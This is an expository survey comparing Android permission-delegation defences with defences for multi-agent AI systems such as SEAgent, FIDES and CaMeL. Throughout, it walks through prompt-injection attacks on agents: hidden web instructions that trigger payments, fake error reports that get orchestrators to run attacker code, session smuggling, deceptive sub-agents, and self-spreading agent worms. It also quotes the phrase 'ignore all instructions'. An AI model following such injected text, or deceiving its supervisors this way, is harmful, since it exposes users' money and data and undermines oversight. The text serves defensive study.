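Better training helps most with requests that are harmful whoever makes them, such as running malware. But many requests to a deputy are ordinary ones from the wrong party. A lock agent should open the front door when the owner asks, but if a search agent sends the same request, the model can't recognise the harm from the wording. To refuse correctly, the model needs reliable information about who started the request and what that party is allowed to do. If the software around the model has that information, it can block the call without relying on the model to refuse.

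## Limiting what a recipient may do after a message arrives

The attacks on Android's Settings and Desk Clock apps worked because Android checked the deputy's permissions and ignored the requester's. Felt and colleagues built a version of Android that takes both into account. Their mechanism, IPC Inspection, is named for inter-process communication, the exchange of messages between running programs. It removes permissions from an app when a less privileged app sends it a message. It treats the recipient as under the sender's influence, whatever the message contains.

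Researchers have since built related defences for agents. These defences all stop some legitimate work, because they restrict every recipient an attacker might have influenced.

### The intersection rule

Let P(D) be the permissions that deputy D currently holds, and P(R) those of requester R. When R sends D a message, Android applies this rule:

P(D) := P(D) ∩ P(R)

Each app starts with the permissions its user granted, and no message can add to them. When a deputy receives a message from a requester, the deputy keeps only the permissions that both apps hold, and the requester's permissions stay the same.

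The rule is transitive. If one app messages a second, which then messages a third, the third keeps only the permissions that all three hold. An attacker therefore gains no extra permissions by sending a request through a trusted app. A deputy that receives messages from several apps also keeps only the permissions it shares with all of them.

On its own, this rule would disrupt apps while people were using them. A message from a game could make a mail app lose permissions while the user was writing an email. Android therefore starts a separate running copy of the deputy to handle the message, and only this copy loses permissions. No copy is needed if the requester already holds all of the deputy's permissions.

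Some apps can't run as several copies. A music player, for example, has to keep track of one playlist. The developer can declare such an app a singleton, but then every message reduces the permissions of the same copy, and they stay reduced until the app closes. A malicious app could exploit this to disable the player, so the developer can also list the permissions that senders must hold. Android then rejects messages from apps that lack them.

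An earlier design for programs let developers restore lost permissions. Felt and colleagues decided against this because they expected some developers to simply restore permissions whenever an error occurred. They also exempted replies, so a requester keeps its permissions when a deputy answers it.

### A worked example with three agents

The same rule could apply to agents. Suppose a user has three, with these permissions:

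| Agent | Permissions |
|---|---|
| Search | {web} |
| Booking | {web, calendar, pay} |
| Payment | {pay, accounts} |

The search agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction and asks the booking agent to pay a deposit to a stranger. The booking agent passes the request to the payment agent. The rule applies twice:

1. Search messages Booking: P(Booking) := {web, calendar, pay} ∩ {web} = {web}
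2. Booking messages Payment: P(Payment) := {pay, accounts} ∩ {web} = ∅

The payment agent now has no permissions, so the payment fails. A check of the booking agent's original permissions would have allowed it.

Now suppose the user has told the search agent to watch a hotel's price and have a room booked if the price falls below $150. The price falls, and the search agent messages the booking agent, which messages the payment agent. The permission sets are the same as before, so the rule blocks this payment too, even though the user asked for it.

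The user could solve this by giving the search agent the "pay" permission. The booking agent would then keep {web, pay} and the payment agent would keep {pay}, which is enough to book the room but also enough to pay the stranger's deposit.

If the payment agent is a singleton, it still has no permissions after the blocked request. When the user later asks it directly to pay an electricity bill, it can't do so until it restarts. Creating a fresh instance for each request avoids this problem.

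The rule also has a weakness that matters more for agents than for apps. It bases trust in a request on the sender's permissions, but an agent with many permissions may be acting on text from someone who has none. In the Now Assist test, both agents had the administrator's permissions, so the rule would not have removed any of the recipient's permissions.

### What IPC Inspection cost app developers

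In tests on Android 2.2, IPC Inspection stopped all the permission re-delegation attacks that Felt and colleagues had found. It also passed tests that covered every kind of communication between apps on the platform. But it does not stop a deputy from handing over private data, such as a saved location, that it obtained earlier for its own use.

To estimate IPC Inspection's effect on legitimate apps, the researchers examined 20 at random. Eleven deliberately offered functions to other apps or used other apps' functions, so their developers might have had to change them. Four apps exposed functions by accident. One of these accepted the location of a software update from any app, apparently because its developer expected only the browser to send it. IPC Inspection would limit misuse of such functions without affecting the app's normal operation.

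Some requesters would have needed permissions that they never used themselves:

- Beer Cloud, which finds bars that serve a particular beer, used another app to scan barcodes. It would have needed the camera permission.
- Blackmoon File Browser shared files through Gmail, and would have needed internet access.
- ScrobbleDroid recorded which songs the user played in Android's Music app. It would have needed four more permissions, because Music had to run as a singleton and would accept messages only from apps with all of its permissions. The function that ScrobbleDroid used did not even need all four.

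This is the same problem as giving the search agent permission to pay. A rule meant to limit authority can lead developers to request more authority, which makes their apps more dangerous if an attacker takes them over. Felt and colleagues suggested that Android instead ask the user to approve a blocked action for both apps together, but they did not build this.

Bugiel, Davi and colleagues raised other practical objections in *Towards Taming Privilege-Escalation Attacks on Android* (2012). Developers did not expect a permission to disappear after the user had granted it, so their apps might crash. Extra copies of apps would also slow the phone. The Linux kernel enforced some permissions, including internet access, separately from Android's other checks, so it was unclear how IPC Inspection would remove those permissions.

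### Quire lets the deputy decide

*Quire*, by Dietz, Shekhar and colleagues, addresses the same attacks without taking permissions away from the deputy. It attaches a call chain, a list of the apps that led to the request, to each message. In the paper's example, a malicious app without the location permission requests the user's position from a trusted map app. The map app calls the location service, which receives the names of both apps and refuses the request because the malicious app lacks the permission.

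An app passes the call chain on by default, so a developer who overlooks the danger still gets some protection. But the app can drop the earlier names and act on its own behalf. A map app might do this if it has a good reason to use the location for an app that can't obtain it directly.

An app gains nothing by adding false names to the chain, because each extra name can only reduce what the chain permits. It can't hide its own identity, because Binder supplies the immediate caller's ID. Quire does not need several copies of an app, and a deputy can save the chain with a request it will handle later.

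Quire also lets apps sign data quickly. In a test application called PayBuddy, a shopping app signs a purchase order and sends it to a payment app, which asks the user to confirm. The payment company's server can then verify which app wrote the order and that the payment app didn't change it. Creating a signature took about 20 microseconds, plus 15 microseconds per kilobyte of data. Checking one took at least 556 microseconds.

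In the hotel example, Quire would let the booking agent drop the search agent's name and book the room. But if the booking agent's model made this decision, the text that prompted the fraudulent deposit could also cause it to drop the name. Ordinary code would have to make the decision, perhaps by comparing the request with an instruction the user had stored.

Quire also can't stop two malicious apps from colluding, as Dietz and colleagues acknowledged, because either app can drop the chain.

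### System-wide policies

Bugiel and colleagues put the decision in Android itself so that apps could not opt out. Their system keeps a graph of apps, system components, files and internet connections, with lines between those that have communicated. Before Android allows a new connection, the system checks whether it would complete a forbidden path through the graph.

One of their rules protects phone calls. Suppose one app can monitor calls and another can access the internet, but neither can do both. The rule forbids any path between them, even through a shared file, because together they could record a call and send it to a stranger.

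The researchers tested the system with 50 popular apps and 25 students. It detected all the attacks they tried, including some by colluding apps, and blocked no legitimate communication. Making a new decision added about six milliseconds on average, and reusing a stored one added less than half a millisecond.

The lack of false alarms surprised the researchers, who attributed it to most apps working alone and seldom contacting each other directly. Agents in a group, however, exist to exchange requests and data, so similar rules would probably block more legitimate work there.

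The policies also protect only against attack patterns that someone has written down. IPC Inspection can stop an unfamiliar attack without a specific rule, as Bugiel and colleagues acknowledged, but it doesn't prevent collusion.

### Taint tracking

The defences above follow messages between apps but not what happens inside each app. Taint tracking follows the data itself by labelling it and copying the label to anything the program derives from it. TaintDroid, an Android research system, labelled private data such as the user's location and warned when it was about to leave the phone.

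Felt and colleagues considered a version that would label the requester's message and check whether it had influenced a protected action. They rejected it because some deputies act as soon as a message arrives, without reading its contents. To catch these cases, the system would have to track how a message affects which instructions run, as well as where its data goes. Doing so independently of the programming language would have slowed programs more than tenfold.

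Detailed taint tracking would probably also have caused a taint explosion, in which labels spread to so much of the program that the system blocks harmless actions. IPC Inspection avoids the overhead of detailed tracking by treating the whole recipient as influenced. Dietz and colleagues similarly noted that taint tracking can catch an app that hands over a saved location, which Quire misses, but is likely to raise more false alarms.

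Taint explosion happens almost immediately with a language model. Any text in the model's context might affect its next output, so once the context includes one untrusted web page, a cautious system has to label everything the model writes afterwards as untrusted.

### What became standard on Android

Google did not make any of these designs a standard protection, and an Android app still keeps all its permissions when it receives a message from a less privileged app. Five years after IPC Inspection, *Practical DIFC Enforcement on Android* (Nadkarni, Andow and colleagues, 2016) still described a "fundamental lack of secrecy guarantees" in smartphone systems such as Android.

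Android later added part of what Quire offered. Since Android 12, an app that fetches protected data for another app can pass on an attribution source, a record of the apps that will receive the data, so that Android can check their permissions too. This record is optional, like the sender identity that Android 14 added to broadcasts, so it protects only the apps whose developers use it.

### SEAgent's policies for groups of agents

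SEAgent, the defence that stopped the smart-lock attack, applies an idea much like Bugiel and colleagues' to agents. It records agents, tools and databases in a graph, with an arrow for each transfer of information. Ji and colleagues label each agent as verified or unverified, and each tool by what it does, how much harm it could cause and whether its results are trustworthy.

A policy combines a path, a condition and a response. One of them covers confused deputies:

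- **Path:** information flows from agent A, through any number of steps, to tool B.
- **Condition:** A is unverified, and B's sensitivity is above "low".
- **Response:** deny the call.

Other policies start from an untrusted tool result instead of an agent. If a fully verified agent reads a hostile web page and then makes a dangerous call, these policies can block the call, while the intersection rule could miss it. A policy can also make SEAgent ask the user, who can refuse, allow the action once, or always allow that pattern.

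SEAgent allows a call if no policy matches it. This reduces false alarms, but a wrong label or a missing policy can let a harmful call through. The labels also stay fixed while the agents run. For the tests, a language model assigned the labels and people corrected its mistakes.

SEAgent reduced the attack success rate from 39.1% to zero on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with hidden instructions in tool results. It also stopped every attack in a second benchmark, InjecAgent, where the unprotected agent failed against 7% to 80% of attacks, depending on their type. But both benchmarks test hidden instructions given to single agents, so the evidence on confused deputies is the smart-lock case study.

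SEAgent's effect on how much work agents completed depended on the test. Ji and colleagues measured the number of correct tool calls on API-Bank, a collection of single-agent tasks. When they gave the agent each task as one request, SEAgent did slightly better than the unprotected agent on tasks with one tool or at least three, and worse on tasks with two. Its false alarm rate was zero for tasks with one or two tools and 5.1% for those with three or more.

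When Ji and colleagues kept the original conversations and used SEAgent's memory system, SEAgent scored 68.3% on average, compared with 73.0% for the unprotected agent. The gap was much larger on two-tool tasks, where SEAgent scored 50.0% and the unprotected agent 74.4%. SEAgent was also slower, taking 5.8 seconds on one-tool tasks instead of 1.8, though Ji and colleagues attribute much of the extra time to the memory system and the short conversations.

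Both false alarms occurred when an agent consulted Wikipedia before saving health data or booking an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. That would remove the false alarms, but the agent would then trust text that almost anyone can edit.

For groups of agents, the researchers measured performance on travel and mortgage tasks with SEAgent's policies switched off, because the benchmark only simulated its tools. SEAgent completed 74% of the travel goals and 63% of the mortgage goals, compared with 72% and 52% for an unprotected system. These results reflect SEAgent's memory system and other components, so they don't show how many legitimate requests its policies would block when agents work together.

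### FIDES hides untrusted text from the planner

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft research system that uses taint tracking but tries to keep the labels from spreading everywhere. Each piece of data has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a list of people who may read it.

When the agent combines data, the result carries the restrictions of every source. If one document is open to A, B and C, and another to B, C and D, then only B and C may read a summary of both. If either document is untrusted, the summary is also untrusted.

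Before each tool call, FIDES checks two kinds of policy. The first allows an action with serious consequences only if trusted data led to it, and the second allows information to be sent only to people who may read it. Some actions must pass both checks.

A simple agent with these policies would lose most of its usefulness after reading one email, because the email would make its whole context untrusted. FIDES instead stores untrusted results in variables. The main model, which plans the work, receives only a variable's name.

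Suppose a user asks for three emails to be summarised and the summary sent to a colleague. The main model puts the emails in a variable and asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarise them. The main model then sends the summary without reading it. A hostile email can make the summary wrong, but can't change who receives it or add another action.

When a plan depends on what the text contains, such as whether an email requests a meeting, FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to yes or no. A single yes-or-no answer is unlikely to carry a prompt injection, so a policy can let the main model act on it. Costa and colleagues did not use this feature in their benchmark because most of the tasks did not need it.

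With its policies on, FIDES allowed none of AgentDojo's attacks to succeed, while 152 succeeded against the basic agent. Without the policies, 21 attacks got through, because the main model could still open the variables and act on what it read. The protection reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed when GPT-4o ran them:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
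| Basic agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic agent with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged across the four areas, completion fell from 84% for the basic agent without policies to 50% for FIDES. The policies alone would have reduced it to 42%, so the variables recovered only part of the loss. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Both models are now old, and newer ones may handle the variables better.

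Many of the failures were intentional. In several banking tasks, the agent must read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES can't distinguish a bill the user wants to pay from an attacker's demand for money.

FIDES also leaves some indirect leaks open. Someone who can observe which tools an agent calls may infer part of what the agent has read. Costa and colleagues accepted this, as TaintDroid's developers had, because a stricter rule would have blocked too many actions. The tests of NeuroTaint showed that FIDES is also weaker when several agents are involved.

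### CaMeL plans before it reads

CaMeL, another research design, separates planning from untrusted data more strictly. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), a privileged model sees the user's request and writes a plan, while a quarantined model with no access to tools processes untrusted text. The plan is a short program, and the software that runs it records where each value came from and checks the security policies before every tool call.

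Text that arrives later can affect values in the plan and determine which branch runs, but it can't add a new action. Policies are still necessary because a changed value can do harm within a valid plan. For example, Ji and colleagues found that untrusted data could change who received access to a home.

CaMeL's designers intended it for one agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) showed that a group of agents can be vulnerable even if CaMeL protects each member. An orchestrator may correctly handle a tool's output as data, then include it in a request to a second agent. The second agent treats the whole request as an instruction from its user and plans accordingly. The researchers call this boundary laundering.

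They also proved that in any system with at least two agents and a tool that returns untrusted data, some user request will cause that data to shape an agent's plan. The proof assumes that a user can ask any agent to call a tool and pass the result to another tool or agent, which is true of most useful systems.

The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, divides each request between agents into instructions, which the recipient's planning model reads, and data, which that model can use by name but not see. The software rejects a request if any tool output has entered the instructions, and it preserves the record of where the data came from. Android's intents similarly put the action in one field and its data in others, a separation that agents lose when they send each other plain sentences.

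To test this, the researchers divided the tools in AgentDojo among several agents and ran 949 attacks against each combination of model and defence:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

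Every attack that succeeded against individually protected agents involved boundary laundering. The low rates in that column probably understate the danger, because the attacks came from a benchmark for single agents and did not target this weakness. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a larger study in which attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every leading model tested.

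*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured a larger loss on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, in which an orchestrator gives work to four specialised agents. Using CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points.

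These figures don't include the effect of security policies, since the researchers ran CaMeL without any. They also had to add a description of each tool's output format, because the planning model writes its program before any tool returns a result.

In the hotel example, multi-CaMeL could allow the booking that the intersection rule blocked. The user's request would produce a plan to book the room if the price falls below $150, and the web page would supply only the price. A hidden demand for a deposit could not add a payment to the plan, but a false price could still trigger the booking. A user who wanted an agent to read a hotel's email and follow any instructions in it would also have to give up some of this protection.

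## Replies and remembered conversations

An attacker can influence a more powerful program just by answering its requests. The false hotel price that triggers an unwanted booking works this way, because the user's own agents asked for the price.

Researchers described such attacks on Android in 2011, and Felt and colleagues deliberately left them out of IPC Inspection. That choice was reasonable for apps but is much riskier for agents, because an agent's model reads each reply as text before it decides what to do next.

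### False responses on Android

A malicious app that intercepts an intent meant for another app can send back a false reply, which Chin and colleagues call a false response attack. Some activities return a result when they close, so a malicious activity can return a false one, and the sending app will hold false information if it trusts that result. A malicious service can likewise return any data it chooses, or report success without doing the work. Some apps also give a service callbacks, functions it can call later, and these may allow further attacks.

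Chin and colleagues advise developers to verify that a result is valid and comes from the expected source. An explicit intent helps establish the source, but validity is harder to check. An app's code can confirm that a barcode has the right number of digits, but not that it is the barcode on the bottle the user scanned.

### Why IPC Inspection exempted replies

IPC Inspection removes permissions from an app that receives a request, but not from an app that receives an answer. Felt and colleagues knew that a malicious answer could make a privileged app do something harmful. They accepted the risk because removing permissions in both cases would have broken legitimate apps.

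Beer Cloud, the app that finds bars, was one of these. After the barcode scanner replied, Beer Cloud had to send the user's location to its own server. The scanner had no location permission, so under the stricter rule Beer Cloud would have lost its location permission when the barcode arrived and could not have finished the search. Such mismatches were common. ScrobbleDroid, for example, held a permission that the Music app lacked, and would have had a similar problem.

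Felt and colleagues also judged that attacks through replies were "not a common case". Their judgment is plausible for apps like Beer Cloud, whose code uses a barcode in a fixed way. A false barcode would presumably lead the user to bars that serve the wrong beer.

The exemption works only if the system can distinguish a reply from a request. IPC Inspection treats a continuous two-way stream differently. Either app might be acting for the other, so it reduces the permissions of both. Felt and colleagues found that web browsers could not recognise replies between websites, because the messages had no field to mark them. Agents have a different problem, because a protocol can correctly label a message as a reply even when its text contains a request.

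### A false report that leads to an attack

An orchestrator relies on its sub-agents to report whether a step worked, and tries something else if it didn't. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) exploited this in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* by placing text that imitated an error message in a file or on a web page. A sub-agent read the text and reported it to the orchestrator as the result of its work. The orchestrator then had another agent run the attacker's code to resolve the supposed error.

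The researchers tested three frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. When the attack came from a web page, it succeeded 45% to 64% of the time on average, depending on the framework and how it coordinated the agents. Success rates for individual models ranged from 2% to 100%. These models are now old, so the rates are mainly of historical interest.

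Earlier kinds of prompt injection succeeded in at most 1% of trials on the same systems. GPT-4o never ran the malicious code when a user asked for it directly, but it often did so after a false error report. A model's refusal of an openly harmful request was therefore a poor predictor of how it would respond to a sub-agent's report.

Information also got lost between agents. In several Crew AI trials, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote a warning beside it, but reported success to the orchestrator. The orchestrator then told it to run the code.

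### Session smuggling

In October 2025, Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, described an attack over A2A that it called agent session smuggling. In the attack, a financial assistant asked another company's research assistant for news about the AI market. The research assistant was malicious and used the open conversation to send other messages before it delivered the news.

In one demonstration, the research assistant asked apparently harmless clarifying questions. The financial assistant's answers revealed its instructions, its tools and the user's earlier conversation. In the other demonstration, the research assistant added requirements to the job, and the financial assistant bought ten shares that the user had not asked for. The researchers could see these exchanges in a developer's interface, but an ordinary user would probably have seen only the news summary.

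Palo Alto Networks says the attack reveals no flaw in A2A. The attack exploits the trust between agents and could work over any protocol that keeps track of a conversation. This description is fair because A2A delivered the messages correctly. In 2011, Android also delivered implicit intents as designed, but developers still made mistakes about which apps to trust.

The company, which sells products that protect AI systems, had not seen the attack outside its own tests. Two demonstrations show that the attack can work, but they don't establish how often it does.

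IPC Inspection's exemption for replies would be dangerous here, because the research assistant's messages all belonged to a conversation that the financial assistant had started. The rule for two-way streams fits better. It would have removed the financial assistant's permission to buy shares as soon as the research assistant, which lacked that permission, sent it a question. But a user who wanted the financial assistant to buy shares based on the research would then have the same problem as Beer Cloud.

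Palo Alto Networks suggests that the client record the user's original request, compare each later instruction with it, and end the conversation if the subject changes. This could catch an instruction to buy shares when the user had asked for news. It would be less reliable against questions about the user's investments, which an honest research assistant might also ask.

### How newer models respond to replies

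Two studies from autumn 2026 tested newer models for the same weakness, although they measured different outcomes from Triedman and colleagues.

In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave an orchestrator four sub-agents, one of which had a harmful goal. They tested eight models as orchestrators in 16 combinations of model and surrounding software. In runs where another sub-agent's contradiction of the harmful reply reached the orchestrator, the orchestrator still acted on the harmful reply 72.0% of the time on average. With the coding tool OpenCode, this rate was 48.6% for GPT-5.6-Sol and 100% for Kimi-K2.6. Harmful sub-agents kept their influence after a contradiction in 760 of the study's 27,826 valid runs.

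Getting more replies was of limited help. When the orchestrator had to consult all four sub-agents and one recommended a dangerous action, a safer recommendation was available in 84.0% of tasks but determined the outcome in only 25.0%. Timing mattered more, as the risk still spread in 13.4% of tasks when the orchestrator changed course before the first action, compared with 56.5% when it did so afterwards.

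Mao and colleagues also tested whether proving that the sub-agents' displayed identities were genuine helped. With Minimax-M3, it increased final harm with all three kinds of surrounding software, though only slightly with one of them. The researchers attribute this to the orchestrator trusting the harmful sub-agent more once its identity was proven. Hiding the identities improved 20 of the 24 measures, but final harm rose slightly in two of the three settings.

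Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Show-Up Attack*, tested whether a malicious sub-agent could get involved in work outside its role. For example, a payment agent has no reason to take part when the user sends a friend a greeting. The attacker could act during one legitimate task, after which the supervisor handled two to four ordinary tasks. The table shows how often the attacker got involved in tasks outside its role when every agent used the same model:

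| Model | Attacker acted alone | Attack also used other agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85% | 73% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 72% | 74% |
| GLM-5.3 | 71% | 69% |
| Kimi-K3 | 63% | 58% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 39% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 28% | 28% |

An attack counted as successful here if the supervisor consulted the attacker or let it coordinate the task. The attacker gained no new tools, and the user's task usually still succeeded, so these figures do not measure theft or damage. But an agent that coordinates a task can see information it should not have, and the user may not notice.

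Gemini-3.6-Flash involved the attacker in 16% of tasks when the attacker simply claimed a larger role, and in 99% when it supplied forged records of past work. Telling the supervisor not to accept other agents' claims of authority cut the success rate of unsupported claims against GPT-5.6-Sol from 83% to 26%, but had little effect when the attacker pretended that its earlier task was still in progress. More reasoning by the models did not reliably help either.

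### What agents remember

IPC Inspection handles a less privileged app's request in a fresh copy of the deputy, and the record of who made the request is lost when that copy closes. But all copies of an app share the same files, so a developer could have the deputy save a request and carry it out later with full permissions. Felt and colleagues expected this to be rare. They also did not try to stop a deputy from doing it maliciously, since a malicious deputy could abuse its permissions directly.

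Agents normally keep earlier messages in context throughout a conversation, and many also store notes for later conversations. A false reply can therefore affect a task that the user has not yet requested.

In one test, Zhang and colleagues gave a system running Qwen3.8-Flash 100 tasks in a row. The attacker acted during nine of them, the last being task 63. By then, the attacker was involved in roughly 20% to 30% of recent ordinary tasks. That rate kept rising after the attacks stopped, because the system had stored the attacker's claims in its memory, and peaked at about 67% near task 80. It later fell as ordinary material accumulated, but never reached zero. This was a single run, so the numbers may not be typical.

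### How SEAgent clears and restores memory

SEAgent, the research system that checks agents' actions against a graph of information flows, also controls what they remember. Ji and colleagues rejected two simpler designs:

- **Keep the context and the graph.** If the user searched the web and later asked for a photo, the graph would connect the two tasks and could raise a false alarm.
- **Keep the context but clear the graph.** A web page could contain an instruction for the agent's next task. The agent would remember the instruction, but the graph would no longer show that it came from the web.

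SEAgent instead clears both after each round, which is one user request and all the work that follows from it. It keeps an archive of user requests and tool results, each labeled with its origin. When the user makes a new request, a model picks the relevant entries, and SEAgent puts them back into the agent's context and restores their connections in the graph. If the agent needs a web page from an earlier round, the page returns with its origin label, and the security policies apply as if the agent had just read it.

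Hostile text in the archive might still influence which entries the model picks, but the model can only select entries, not rewrite them or change their labels. Ji and colleagues argue that a restored entry is therefore no more dangerous than when it first arrived.

Clearing the context also affects performance. In tests with groups of agents, SEAgent used 32% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes) on travel tasks and 39% fewer on mortgage tasks. But users had to send more messages, an average of 3.13 per travel task instead of 2.67.

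A reset between rounds would not have stopped session smuggling, because the attack took place within a single request. SEAgent might have stopped it. SEAgent also records replies, so its graph would have shown a path from the research assistant, through the financial assistant, to the tool for buying shares. It would have blocked the purchase if someone had labelled the research assistant as unverified and the tool as sensitive.

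### Messages that copy themselves

Stored text is more dangerous if it also makes an agent send copies of it to other agents. Two early experiments showed that this was possible, Morris II in email assistants and Prompt Infection in groups of agents. According to Triedman and colleagues, Prompt Infection led systems running GPT-4o to take harmful actions more than 80% of the time.

*AgentWorm* (2026) reports a controlled test with five models on a production-scale agent framework. A single message could start the attack, which survived restarts and spread to every new agent the infected one met. The controls that could stop it were off in every real deployment the researchers examined. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes an attack that also spread between frameworks, through files the agents kept.

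Clearing an agent's context does not remove instructions that the agent reloads from a file. A reset therefore has to cover stored files and settings as well as the conversation, or at least keep a record of where their contents came from.

### Separating instructions from data

Researchers have studied attacks on groups of agents more than defences against them. Shi and colleagues identified 44 works that mainly evaluate the security of such systems. Of these, 42 tested an attack or failure, but only 16 of those also tested a defence.

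One defence is to ignore every instruction in a reply, but this also blocks legitimate ones, as with FIDES in the banking tests. *RAISED* (2026) gives another example of a legitimate instruction, in which a tool result includes a request for the agent to enter a code sent to the user's inbox.

A filter could try to remove only the malicious instructions. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tested two filters, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, on 8,400 emails. The emails came in pairs that differed by one clause, which asserted authority in one version and was neutral in the other. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the filters scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart. The test was deliberately hard because the emails contained none of the usual attack phrases, such as "ignore all instructions", but an attacker can also avoid those phrases.

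Filters do better in some settings. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that, in a system of six agents, cleaning messages as they entered or left each agent reduced the success rate of indirect prompt injection from 43% to 9.5%. Signing messages and recording their origin reduced the success rate of injections between agents from 31% to 2.8%. However, a malicious agent can sign its own replies, just as it can sign its own card.

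### Replies without free text

FIDES and CaMeL are designed to keep untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) lets that model receive information from the text, but only as whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list. David Wagner co-wrote both this paper and the 2011 study of Android messages by Chin and colleagues.

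The researchers built three agents this way:

| Agent | Untrusted text | What the deciding model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | Product reviews | The median of the reviews' scores for support and for relevance, and the number of reviews |
| Calendar | Another person's emails | Suggested meeting times from a fixed set |
| Software repair | A bug report | The type of bug, its likely location in the code, and a repair plan written without access to the report |

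None of the researchers' prompt injection attacks succeeded against these agents. The researchers also limited the length of lists, because an attacker could encode a message in a long series of numbers. The calendar agent can still add a meeting description to the user's calendar, because ordinary code copies it there without showing it to the model that makes decisions.

This method requires the developer to know in advance what a reply may contain, so it suits a question about meeting times better than an open-ended research task, where the most useful fact may be unexpected. It is also a design from research that developers must build into each agent, and A2A still allows free text in replies.

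Typed replies, like CaMeL, don't prevent lies. A dishonest review can still earn a high score, though the median limits the effect of any single review. Jacob and colleagues exclude misleading information from the attacks they try to prevent. *SPA* (2026) describes an agent that follows the user's plan but sends money to a bank account chosen by an attacker.

An agent with typed replies is therefore in much the same position as Beer Cloud. A false answer can corrupt a value the agent uses, but can't give the agent a new task. For a value as important as a bank account number, the software still has to check the answer, as Chin and colleagues advise, for example against an account the user has already saved.

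## Authority passed along inside a message

In most of the attacks described so far, the message carried data or a request, and the app or agent that received it already had the permission to act. A message can also carry permission. An Android app can lend part of its authority to the recipient of an intent, and an agent can send another agent an access token. Anyone who obtains such a message can use the authority in it.

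*A certified reference validation mechanism for the permission model of Android* (Betarte, Campo and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways for an Android app to delegate its permissions: a pending intent and a grant of access to a particular data address.

### Pending intents

A pending intent is an intent that one app prepares for another to send later. For example, a music app attaches one to its notification so that a tap opens the player. Android stores the intent and gives the music app a reference to it, which the app can pass on. According to Android Developers' *PendingIntent*, whoever uses the reference sends the intent with the creator's identity and permissions. The reference keeps working after the creator's process has ended, and only the creator can cancel it.

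A pending intent is close to the capability that Hardy proposed after the incident at Tymshare, because a single object identifies an action and authorises its holder to perform it. But the creator can leave parts of a pending intent blank for the holder to fill in. Some features need this, such as replying to a message from inside a notification. If the creator leaves too much blank, the holder decides what the pending intent does.

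*Ghera* (2017), a collection of Android vulnerabilities for testing security tools, includes a pending intent with no action set. A malicious app declares a matching filter, receives the pending intent and adds an action, which runs in the context of the app that created the pending intent. Android Developers' *Pending intents* warns that an attacker can use unset fields like this to reach components that the creating app has closed to other apps.

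### Why interception does more harm

An app that intercepted Nationwide Bus's broadcasts learned roughly where the user was, but gained no new powers. An app that intercepts a pending intent, however, can act as the app that created it. Permission checks don't stop this, because Android checks the creator's permissions and the creator has them. Chin and colleagues warned in 2011 that an app could accidentally transfer permissions by sending an intent to the wrong recipient.

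Permission to use a single data address carries a similar risk on a smaller scale. Each item in a content provider has an address, and an app can attach permission to read or write that address to an intent. For example, an email app can let an image viewer open one attachment without access to the rest of the mail, as Android Developers' *Restrict interactions with other apps* explains. According to Android Developers, the permission lasts while the receiving activity's stack of screens is active or, if a service received it, while that service runs.

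An eavesdropper who intercepts only the address of some data still needs permission to open it. If the intent also carries a grant, the eavesdropper can open the data, according to a draft coding rule from SEI, a software institute at Carnegie Mellon University. The grant exposes only the data at that address, whereas a badly built pending intent can expose any function its creator is allowed to use.

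When an app shares a file or requests a photo through one of the standard actions, Android gives the recipient read and write access to the address, even if the sender didn't ask for it. Android Developers says Google plans to change this in Android 18 and advises developers to grant the necessary access explicitly.

### Android's later rules for pending intents

Google first offered a safer setting for pending intents and later required developers to choose whether to use it, much as it did for exported components.

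| Protection | Effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Immutable flag | The holder can't fill in blank fields | Available since Android 6 |
| Declared mutability | The developer must mark each pending intent as mutable or immutable | Required for apps that target Android 12 or higher |
| Named recipient | Android rejects a mutable pending intent that names no component or app | Applies to apps that target Android 14 or higher, with an opt-out |
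| One-shot flag | The pending intent works only once | Optional |

Google's documentation is inconsistent about when the second rule began. The page on pending intent risks dates a similar requirement to Android 11, but the class reference and Google's guide to its code checker both give Android 12. Before the rule, Android treated every pending intent as mutable unless the developer specified otherwise.

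The rule in Android 14 addresses the case in *Ghera* most directly. According to Android Developers, Android throws an exception when an app tries to create such a pending intent, so the developer finds the mistake before an attacker does. A developer can turn off the check with a flag whose name includes "unsafe".

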